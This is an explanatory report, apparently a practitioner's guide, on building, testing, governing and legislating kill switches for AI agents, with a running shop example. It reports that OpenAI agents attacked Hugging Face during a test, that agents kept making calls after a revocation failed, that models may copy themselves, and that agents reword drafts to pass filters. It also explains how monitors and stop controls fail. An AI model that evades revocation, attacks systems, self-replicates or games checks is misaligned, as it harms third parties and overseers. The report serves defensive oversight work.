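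Another option is to limit how many times a token can be used. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) points out that under any time limit, a faster agent can do more damage, while a token good for *n* actions allows at most *n* after revocation, however fast the agent is. In his simulation, an agent performing 100 actions per time step completed 6,000 unauthorised actions under a 60-step token and 50 under a 50-use token. Parakhin, who works at Okta, did not test a live system, and the results mostly restate his formulas. The limit also applies to each token separately, so ten sub-agents with a 50-use token each could take a total of 500 actions.

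The table applies each method to the shop's example and gives the worst case.

| How the service treats the token | Longest stop latency | Wrong emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it until it expires after 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 1,500 |
| Refuses it after an event that takes 15 minutes to arrive | 15 minutes | 600 |
| Accepts it until it expires after 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 400 |
| Accepts it for 50 sends | 2.5 minutes | 350 |
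| Checks with the issuer or gateway before every send | Close to zero | 300 |

Even a confirmed revocation may not have taken effect everywhere. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) set up eight tool gateways that each cached an agent's permissions. When the researchers revoked the permissions, two servers stored and acknowledged the event, and each was supposed to pass it to four gateways. The researchers then blocked one server's connection to its gateways. The acknowledgements looked normal, but those four gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. This figure doesn't measure how often such faults happen, because the researchers decided in advance how many calls to route to those gateways.

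Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a working AI agent, which could retry or change its approach after each result. When the revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. With the same kind of fault, the agent made 344 more calls, and 145 of them changed files or database records.

### A switch that may already be broken

A kill switch may go unused for a year. If a software update breaks it during that time, its operators won't find out until the next test or emergency.

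Engineers describe this risk with the rate of hidden failures, λ, and the interval between tests, τ. Suppose each test finds every fault and staff repair it at once. On average, a fault appears halfway through the interval and stays hidden for the remaining τ/2. The switch is therefore broken about λτ/2 of the time, which is also its chance of failing in an emergency that comes at a random moment.

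If the switch develops one hidden failure every two years, λ is 0.5 a year. With yearly tests, the approximation gives a 0.25 probability that the switch fails when someone needs it. The exact average, 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ), is about 0.21, because a switch that is already broken can't break again. With monthly tests, both formulas give about 0.02. The failure rate is only illustrative, and an operator would have to estimate its own from faults found in drills. At this rate or any lower one, testing monthly instead of yearly makes the switch roughly ten to twelve times less likely to fail when needed.

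The test also has to cover the whole switch. Suppose the monthly test ends the agents' processes but never tries the old tokens, so it misses a fifth of the possible faults. Those faults build up until somebody runs a full test. If full tests happen every three years, the average chance of failure is about 0.15, not much better than with a full test once a year. A lease helps because the agents stop when the control service can no longer renew it, and somebody will notice.

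A second switch helps less if the same cause can disable both. Suppose two switches have the same illustrative failure rate and are tested monthly. In 10,000 emergencies, one switch alone would fail about 205 times. If the two broke down for entirely separate reasons, both would be broken about 6 times. If a tenth of each switch's failures had a cause that disables both, such as an expired administrator login, both would be broken about 25 times, and the shared cause would account for about 21 of those. Adding a third switch with the same weakness couldn't reduce the number below about 21.

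Two buttons on different screens that send the same command to the same gateway are practically one switch. They may also share a network, a cloud supplier, a list of agents to stop or the one employee who knows the procedure. A better second switch works by a different route. For example, the shop's mail company could agree to suspend the account after a telephone call. Staff should test that route with the main control service switched off.

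### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, partly because an automatic limit had stopped working seven years earlier. This account comes from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

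In late July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that routed its share orders. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once turned Power Peg on, so when customers' orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server ran Power Peg.

Power Peg split a large order into small ones and counted the shares traded so it could stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. The counter no longer stopped Power Peg, but nobody discovered this until the function ran again. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion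 that it would have to buy back.

Several controls were missing or disconnected:

- Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no control that compared the orders leaving it with those coming in.
- The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it blocked nothing.
- The monitoring screen raised no alerts and didn't display the limits. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong when staff most needed them.
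- An internal system sent 97 emails about the Power Peg error before the market opened, the first of them at about 8.01 am. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- Staff had no written procedure for a serious incident.

The order doesn't divide the 45 minutes into detection, decision and stopping. Senior staff saw large positions building up as the market opened, so detection was probably quick. Staff seem to have spent much of the remaining time looking for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, engineers removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg too. Disconnecting the router would not have required finding the cause. If the loss grew evenly, each minute of searching cost about $10 million.

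### Kill functions in trading rules

Knight was already subject to a rule intended to prevent this. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, covers brokers with direct access to the markets. The SEC says it requires controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that look wrong or duplicated. Firms must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. The controls the SEC lists work automatically rather than through an emergency button, so detecting a fault they cover and deciding to stop it take almost no time.

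In its own review, Knight had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but it had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to have a kill function. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses, and to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client behind each order. ESMA, the European markets regulator, clarified in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm may use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button or piece of software, provided that one decision can withdraw every order at once. The regulation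 also has articles on stress testing and annual self-assessment.

A trading order is easier to stop than most of what an agent does, because the firm can cancel it at the trading venue until it executes. When the shop's agent edits a customer's record or sends an email, the action usually takes effect immediately, leaving nothing to cancel. The nearest equivalent to an unexecuted order is a draft waiting in an outbox. Even in trading, cancellation wouldn't have reversed Knight's 4 million completed trades, and the router would have kept sending new orders unless the firm had also blocked them.

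Trading also has a second stop outside the firm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's orders themselves, for instance when the member can't or when the order book fills with erroneous duplicates. An agent may act through dozens of unrelated services that have no such duty, and the shop would have to make its own arrangements with each. The shop also can't easily set a limit equivalent to Knight's capital threshold, because software can add up a broker's positions in dollars but can't total wrong promises to customers in the same way. The shop can only limit what it can count, such as refunds per hour. A persistent agent might also look for another way to carry out an action that was refused, which a trading program doesn't normally do.

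### A stop drill

A drill should show how long the complete stop takes and what still works afterward. TechTarget recommends controlled shutdowns in production to measure the response time, verify that credentials no longer work and confirm that agents can't bypass the switch. The shop could run such a drill monthly, during a quiet hour, while the agents are doing harmless work.

Staff first start every kind of activity that might outlast a stop. One agent and two sub-agents, on different machines, send numbered emails to addresses the shop owns. A long command runs on a test database, a script runs without the model, and a scheduled job is due five minutes after the planned stop. Each agent gets fresh tokens just before the stop order, because a token that expired during the drill would make the switch look faster than it is. The workload should match the shop's busiest hour, since Knight's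 monitor fell behind only under heavy load.

The person on duty then uses the real switch, with the usual login, and cuts all the layers as in an emergency. Later drills repeat this with the control service down, the usual login failing, or one gateway unable to receive the order, as in Liu and colleagues' test. The shop also needs an occasional unannounced drill in which staff have to notice a harmless but visible fault. Otherwise it can only guess the times to detect and decide, which account for at least 300 emails in the example.

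Staff record the time of the order and the time of the last effect at each route's destination, which is the last arrival in the test mailbox for email and the last changed record for the database. The stop latency is the longest interval between the order and any route's last effect. An average would hide a single route that stayed open. Staff should also record when the gateway accepted its last request. If that was 2 seconds after the order but the last email arrived 90 seconds after it, the delay comes from work already in progress, and a faster gateway won't help. These measurements require the machines' clocks to agree. Liu and colleagues kept theirs within 10 milliseconds, but a difference of up to a second is acceptable for the shop.

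*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what can keep an agent's authority in effect after a stop. The table gives a check for each of the main items.

| Possible leftover | How staff look for it |
|---|---|
| Old token or open session | Try it at every service that used to accept it |
| Queued message or automatic retry | Inspect the queues and keep counting arrivals in the test mailbox |
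| Timer or scheduled job | Keep watching until after it was due |
| Webhook, an automatic call from another service that can start an agent | Trigger it after the stop |
| Sub-agent or other process | List the processes on every machine, including those that the agents weren't supposed to use |
| Reservation or unfinished operation at another company | Ask that company for its final status |

Zhu and Wang also ran a small experiment on which measures stop work an agent has already scheduled. In both tests where they only cancelled the task, the system acknowledged the cancellation, but the scheduled action still took effect. It also took effect when they withdrew the agent's authority centrally but put no block at the destination. When they added the block, the destination refused the action in both tests. They used their own software and harmless records, with no outside services, so the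 results illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often real products fail.

The watch has to last long enough to catch the slowest leftover activity. With 60-minute tokens it must last over an hour, and with a nightly job, until the next morning. The machines and accounts in the drill should stay stopped for that long, which is a good reason to keep them separate from the ones that answer customers.

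Under Khan's definition, a stop works if the run has no further effect after the operator sees the stop confirmed. This is a good pass mark, but the shop should add a time limit calculated from the exposure formula. If it can tolerate 350 wrong emails and its staff need 15 minutes, the stop latency can't exceed 2.5 minutes. The drill passes only if the last effect falls within the limit, nothing happens during the rest of the watch, and staff have accounted for every item in the table. Zhu and Wang's method classifies the result as stopped, not stopped or unknown. If a service gives no final status, the result is unknown, and the shop should treat it as a failure until it can get an answer.

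Staff should check the restart separately. Khan found that LangGraph, a popular framework, could repeat a completed action when a paused run resumed, so staff should look for duplicate emails. They should also confirm that old tokens still don't work, and they have to remove everything the drill created. In October 2011, Knight accidentally used data from a weekend disaster-recovery test to generate price quotes when trading began on Monday, a mistake that cost nearly $7.5 million.

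A switch can pass many drills in a row and still be unreliable. If each drill were an independent trial, a switch that failed 22% of the time would pass twelve in a row about 5% of the time. The faults found and repaired are often more informative than the number of passes because they show which layers break and how quickly.

### Published stop times

There are few published stop times for AI agents and even fewer drill results. The most specific figure is Nvidia's claim of a quarantine within milliseconds, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper on controlling agents, repeats as the company's own statement. That figure doesn't include the time needed to halt every agent, cancel work at other companies and invalidate all old tokens.

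TechTarget says a kill switch should act in fractions of a second but gives no measurements. At the shop's rate of 20 emails a minute, a stop that takes half a second instead of five prevents one or two emails, and people still need 15 minutes to act. This speed matters much more when software triggers the stop automatically or when an agent takes thousands of actions a minute.

Most of the research records whether stops fail but doesn't time them. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* tests whether a web agent halts after it encounters a stop signal, and whether the same signal wrongly halts agents on 250 legitimate tasks. Khan's tests of frameworks record whether an action occurred after the stop. Parakhin measures time, but in simulated steps that don't correspond to any product. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor for the longest time from the stop order to the last effect, along with how many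 agents were running, under what load, and which outside services the test included.

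## Deciding who may stop the agents, and when

### Nine days in July 2026

Nobody can use a kill switch effectively until they know there is something to stop. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing where it had come from. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were the likely source and moved to contain them. It announced this the next day.

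By 20 July the attack had been over for a week, so even a switch that halted every agent within a second would have changed nothing at Hugging Face if OpenAI had first used it that day. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to use it by 11 July, when it didn't know that its agents were about to attack anyone. Hugging Face knew about the attack but couldn't halt the agents and didn't know whom to call.

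Perez argues that any rule for stopping agents has to specify whose knowledge counts. An operator should at least give outsiders a way to report its agents and have someone on duty to read the reports. The shop could put a phone number at the bottom of every email its agent writes.

OpenAI has since overhauled its monitoring. Axios reports that an AI model now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the attack, and it's much easier to build a detector for a known attack than for a new one.

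### Automatic triggers and false alarms

Software could also stop the agents automatically as soon as it detects trouble. Whether that is sensible depends largely on how rare the trouble is.

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, and one of them is harmful. A detector catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it raises 0.9 true alarms and about 100 false ones (9,999 × 0.01), so about one alarm in 112 is genuine (0.9 / (0.9 + 99.99)).

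If every alarm triggered the global switch, the operator's whole business would stop about every 14 minutes. If each alarm paused only the flagged session, the same detector would interrupt one session in a hundred, which most operators could tolerate.

An automatic stop is worthwhile when the harm it prevents while a person checks the alarm outweighs the cost of false stops. With 111 false alarms for every true one, the harm prevented in a bad session has to exceed 111 times the cost of a false stop. If pausing a customer's session costs £1 in delay and annoyance, an automatic pause is worthwhile when a harmful session would do more than £111 of damage during the check. If a global stop costs £5,000, the damage would have to exceed £555,000.

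A better detector that wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless sessions and still caught 90% of harmful ones would raise about one false alarm a day, and nearly half of all its alarms would be genuine. But reducing false alarms usually makes a detector miss more harmful behaviour, and 90% is already higher than the rate Anthropic's monitoring achieved in the company's own tests. According to Axios, the research nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which have been patched.

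Requiring two detectors to agree helps if they make different mistakes. If their errors were independent, the pair would raise about one false alarm and 0.81 true alarms a day. If the second detector also flagged a tenth of the sessions the first wrongly flagged, there would be ten false alarms a day, and about 7% of the joint alarms would be genuine. Two detectors built on the same model will probably share many errors.

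Fixed limits produce fewer false alarms because they are based on what an agent has done, not on a guess about its intent. For example, a gateway can refuse the 51st refund in an hour whether or not the agent has been hijacked. The automatic controls in trading work in much the same way. However, fixed limits cover only what somebody thought to limit.

A sudden group of alarms is also stronger evidence than a single one. With 100 false alarms spread evenly over the day, an average of 0.7 arrive every ten minutes, so ten in ten minutes would practically never happen by chance. They could still have a harmless common cause, such as a software update that changed how every agent writes. The operator can respond to such a group with something stronger than a session pause but weaker than a global stop.

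| What happens | What software does at once | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| The detector flags one session | Pauses the session and holds its drafts | Whether to resume or end it |
| An agent reaches a fixed limit | Refuses the request and pauses that agent | Whether the agent or the limit is wrong |
| The detector flags ten sessions in ten minutes | Blocks edits and payments by all agents and holds all outgoing messages | Whether to use the global switch |
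| An outsider reports an attack, or staff see something they can't explain | Nothing | Whether to use the global switch |

OpenAI says it wants to go further and develop "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The argument for this is that people react too slowly. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a minute will take 15,000 in the 15 minutes the shop's staff need to notice a problem and decide what to do. The response may take longer at night, when someone has to be woken. The shop can also usually recover from a false stop, but it can't undo the copying of its customer database.

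This argument is strongest when the possible harm is very large. A stop that prevents £50 million of damage is worth a £5,000 interruption even if only one alarm in 112 is genuine. But this detector would also cause 100 useless interruptions a day, and staff would soon disconnect the trigger. An automatic global stop therefore needs a trigger that almost never occurs in normal work, such as an agent opening a credential that no job requires.

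OpenAI's current rule is a compromise. Responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If nobody can decide, the agents stop, which is safer than letting them run. The rule also needs enough staff. Checking the example's 100 daily alarms at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours, more than one person could work in a day. Overloaded staff might start clearing alarms without reading them, since 99% of the alarms in the example are false.

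### Who may stop and who may restart

Many people should be able to stop the agents, but few should be able to restart them. Restarting them by mistake may let the original problem continue while everyone believes it is over, whereas a mistaken stop loses some work.

On each shift, the shop should name one person whose duty is to use the switch, and a deputy in case that person can't be reached. Permission alone isn't enough. Perez recounts that in February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Every rider was allowed to press the clearly marked stop button, but nobody had been given the job.

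The person on duty should be able to stop the agents without a manager's approval or a diagnosis. Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. The shop could have a rule that if two people can't explain an agent's behaviour within five minutes, they stop it. Managers also have to accept some unnecessary stops, because an employee reprimanded for a false alarm will wait longer next time.

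IT Brew raises the harder question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT controls the switch for an agent inside purchased software. Both should be able to stop the agent, because each may notice something the other can't. The contract should say whom the vendor will call before or immediately after a stop, and that the vendor won't restart the agent without the customer's agreement.

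For a restart, the shop could require two people, one of whom isn't responsible for getting the agent's work done. They would confirm that:

- they know the cause, or have removed the tool or data involved
- old tokens no longer work
- the email or file that misled the agent is no longer where it can read it
- somebody has checked the drafts still waiting in the outbox

The agent should then restart with reduced permissions. It might search orders and draft replies for a day before it gets the refund tool back.

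### Authenticating the order

The control service has to check who is ordering a stop. Everyone on the list should have a personal login protected by a physical security key, so that the log shows who acted and the shop can remove one person without changing anyone else's access. The login should only allow its holder to stop agents, so that a thief who obtained it couldn't restart an agent, read customer records or add names to the list. Each order should carry the time and a unique number, so that nobody can record a genuine order and send it again later.

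These checks can lock out the staff if the login service fails during the emergency, so the shop needs another way to stop the agents, such as phoning the company that hosts its servers. That company should call back on a number it already has on file, because a panicked caller may be an impostor.

An outsider who gains control of the switch can cause an outage without touching the agents. Requiring two people to approve a global stop would make this harder but would also delay genuine stops. A better rule for the shop is to let one person's order take effect at once and immediately alert a second person. If the order is false, the second person can begin the restart checks, and the outage lasts as long as those checks take. A company whose agents help run a hospital might reasonably require two people for a global stop and one for a scoped stop.

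Automatic triggers let outsiders stop an agent without logging in. Somebody who guesses what the detector looks for can send the shop emails that set it off. If each alarm pauses only the session that read the email, the sender mostly interrupts their own correspondence with the shop. But ten such emails in ten minutes would trigger the wider block in the table. The shop can make this harder by counting alarms from one sender, or from several newly created addresses, as a single alarm. It should also keep the automatic response mild enough that an attacker or competitor gains little by triggering it.

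### Ending an agent's legal authority

A stopped agent may leave behind promises and orders that other people still rely on. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The shop should assume it may have to honour promises its agent made before the stop. It should also tell suppliers and the payment company that the agent no longer acts for the shop, since they can't see that the agent's process has ended.

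*Law at the Speed of AI*, which cites that case, proposes a more formal method. A registry would tie each agent to a legally responsible person, and software would check the agent's authority each time it acted. The paper calls withdrawing that authority "the legal kill switch". It also argues that organisations should admit only registered agents. A supplier could then refuse an agent whose authority had ended, even if it was still running on a machine its operator couldn't reach.

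This works only where the other party checks. The paper lists participants outside the framework as a limitation and empirical validation as an open question. Its claim about present duties is more immediately useful. It argues that published incidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable, so a responsible director could not authorise such an agent without measures that limit its authority and allow someone to revoke it. This is the authors' reading of negligence and company law, mainly in Australia and England, and they are promoting their own architecture.

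### Stopping services that others rely on

A stop does more harm when more people depend on the agent. Perez reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice, according to an Axios article that Perez cites. It had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it could not limit the stop to foreign nationals and withdrew both models from everyone.

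The restart was more orderly. A method of bypassing the models' safeguards had prompted the order, so Anthropic trained a filter to block it, and access returned in stages until 1 July. Customers were without Fable 5 for up to 19 days. Anthropic disputed the need for the order, arguing that the bypass was narrow and already known and that nobody had shown any harm.

In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that losing a model can disrupt a customer's work overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are more exposed because many depend on the same few models. They recommend listing which processes use which model, preparing a fallback for the important ones and avoiding dependence on one supplier. Staff should be able to turn automatic failover off when they stop the agents themselves, and turn it on when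 the supplier has stopped the service.

An operator can reduce the harm of stopping an agent by deciding in advance what will replace it. The shop can send customers an automatic message with its opening hours and have staff answer urgent emails. Without a substitute, the expected harm from a false stop is higher, so a global stop should require stronger evidence. But staff will also be reluctant to press the switch when they should, which is a good reason not to depend on an agent that has no substitute.

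Most organisations seem unprepared for either problem. ITPro reports that the software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. It sells security products, so it has an interest in a high figure.

### What the laws and bills would require

A law can require a company to be able to stop its AI system, give an official the power to order a stop, or both. The government issued the June stop order under export controls, which were not written for this purpose, and did not publish the directive or state its exact legal basis.

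Perez gives some evidence about whether the authority to stop a system or the technical means is missing in practice. He had two language models classify about 1,400 reports of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked someone with the authority to order it, while cases of physical harm and incidents with agents mostly lacked the technical means. The classifications are the models' judgements, but they suggest that the power to order an agent stopped would often achieve little without a duty to build the means of stopping it.

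The table shows the main measures in early December 2026.

| Measure | Duty to be able to stop | Power to order a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | Yes, for the largest AI companies | Yes, for the secretary of homeland security | In committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate and House versions | Yes, for companies that sell advanced models | None in the Senate version, which leaves the decision to the company | Not passed |
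| Stop Rogue AI Act, US House | Standards for everyone, binding only on federal agencies and contractors | None | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, US House | Audits and assessments instead | Yes, for the secretary of commerce | Not passed |
| California's recommendations | Yes, for developers of large systems | Yes, for state officials | Not law |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems | None in this article | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

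The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the American bills. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

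Under a separate power, the secretary of homeland security could order a stop after deciding, in consultation with the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage, and a system hiding its actions from monitoring. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that could cover fairly minor misbehaviour, although any order must be proportionate.

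After an order, the company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. That maximum daily penalty is 4% of annual revenue from the system for a company at the revenue threshold, but 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion a year from its system.

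The bill doesn't specify when an order ends or what the company must show before it restarts. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's systems, but the bill doesn't settle this, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

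Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to install a kill switch but leave its use to them. Kennedy tried to pass it by unanimous consent on 16 September 2026, but Senator Rand Paul objected, which blocked that route without defeating the bill. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports Paul's argument that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and the software doctors use to check prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the question, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September.

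The Stop Rogue AI Act is closer to the shop's problem because it concerns the organisations that run agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it and revoking its access at any time. Josh Gottheimer's office announced the bill on 9 September, and ITPro dates its introduction to 15 September. Verified identities might help a victim find out whose agents are attacking it, but only if the agents present them.

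The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development when its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it wouldn't require an incident to have happened first.

None of these bills is likely to pass easily. Lieu wants his passed before the current Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and Lieu will join the House leadership. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that passage will be difficult, partly because President Trump opposes anything that might hinder the industry. He and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord in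 September, but it is voluntary.

California could act sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked officials and outside experts to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. It did not require anyone to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown.

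The resulting report recommends requiring developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut them down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also recommends letting state officials order a stop if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that an order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, and investigate what had happened. The proposal is better than the federal bill on this point, because the bill has no rules for ending a stop.

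California has no such power yet. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. A federal law might later limit what they pass. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

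Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it halts in a safe state. The Act doesn't specify what a safe state is for a given system. High-risk uses include hiring and credit decisions, and the shop's support agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

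South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization comes closest among Asian laws to a kill-switch provision, because it provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it. This duty covers only the content, so an agent with access to tools could keep running. Perez examined forty instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume.

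### Could one switch stop every copy?

Much of the public argument is about a universal switch that could stop a dangerous model wherever it runs. The practical objection is that nobody knows where all the copies are. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and company networks as well as in data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

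Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. Anyone can then download and run them, and the developer can't recall the copies. An intruder might also steal a private model's weights, or the model might copy itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Anthropic's October 2026 research, *AI Models May Be Capable of Self-Replicating without Access to a Datacenter*. If that is right, even shutting down every large data centre might not stop a model.

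Ted Lieu's best reply is that his bill doesn't need to reach every copy. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office, he says that advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, are the ones already breaking into other companies. Those models normally run on computers that the developer controls or rents, and only a few companies meet the bill's thresholds. Anthropic's response in June supports him, because a single company was able to withdraw two of the most capable models from all their users on the day it received the order.

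DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that a government order would still rely on the cooperation of private, profit-driven firms, and that models may eventually become able to bypass a switch. Anthropic complied in June while disputing the order. A company that has lost control of its servers might be unable to comply, however large the fine.

Axios describes a 2024 plan from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for stopping copies of a model outside the developer's control. AI chips would work only with a valid licence, so a stolen model would stop when the licence for its chips expired, even if nobody knew where it was. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need to be made harder to bypass, and the countries with access to the chips would have to cooperate. The plan wouldn't cover older chips that lack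 the mechanism. The licensing system would also be an attractive target, since anyone who controlled it could switch off far more computing than the dangerous model used.

The critics' objections to a universal switch are sound, but a narrower one is feasible, as Lieu says. A developer can stop a closed model for all its users at once, as long as the only copies are on machines the developer controls. Once someone has copied the weights elsewhere, the switch cuts off the developer's paying customers but leaves the copy running. The AI Kill Switch Act treats a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, but the government could order a stop only after the access had occurred. Any earlier stop would be up to the developer, whose staff would have to detect the attempt first.

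## Building a single outbox for messages to people

### From draft to delivery

A customer emails the kitchen-appliance shop to ask whether she can return a toaster she bought three weeks ago. The agent looks up her order and calls its "submit draft" tool with the number of her email and the text of a reply. It doesn't supply an address. The outbox, a small conventional program on a separate machine, then takes over:

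1. It saves the draft under a number of its own, so that a crash can't lose it.
2. It checks whether staff have stopped outgoing mail.
3. It looks up who sent the original email, makes her the only recipient and checks that the agent may write to her.
4. It checks the text against fixed rules, such as no attachments, no links to other companies' sites and no card numbers.
5. It counts the messages sent in the past hour, and the messages sent to this customer today.
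6. It holds the draft for 20 minutes.
7. It repeats the stop and count checks, records that it is about to send, passes the message to the mail company and records the answer.

Nylas, a company that sells email accounts for software, recommends a similar order of checks in its guide to autonomous email agents. The stop flag comes first because it must override everything else. The recipient check comes before the count, so a refused message doesn't use up the allowance. Nylas' sample program has no hold, so it checks the flag only once. An outbox that holds messages must check the flag again when the hold ends, or a draft that passed at 10.00 would go out at 10.20 even if staff had used the switch at 10.10.

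The sample sends each message before it updates its count and its log. If the program crashes between those steps, a customer may receive an email that appears in neither. Recording the intention to send before sending avoids this, although a crash can then leave a record that doesn't show whether the message was sent. The sample also keeps its count in memory, so a restart resets it to zero. A program that kept crashing and restarting could send far more than its limit, which is a good reason to keep the count on disk.

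When the outbox rejects a draft, it should show staff which rule applied but show the agent only that the draft was rejected. An agent given the rule may keep rewording the draft until it passes. Several rejections in a row are a reason to pause the agent.

### Credentials and recipients

The agent can bypass these checks if it can send mail without the outbox. Only the outbox should hold the mail company's key, and the shop has to revoke the agent's old mailbox password. Nylas recommends putting every check in one function, so that the agent has "exactly one way to send". But if that function runs inside the harness, an agent that can run commands may be able to read the key, because it is on the same machine. Putting the outbox on a separate machine prevents this.

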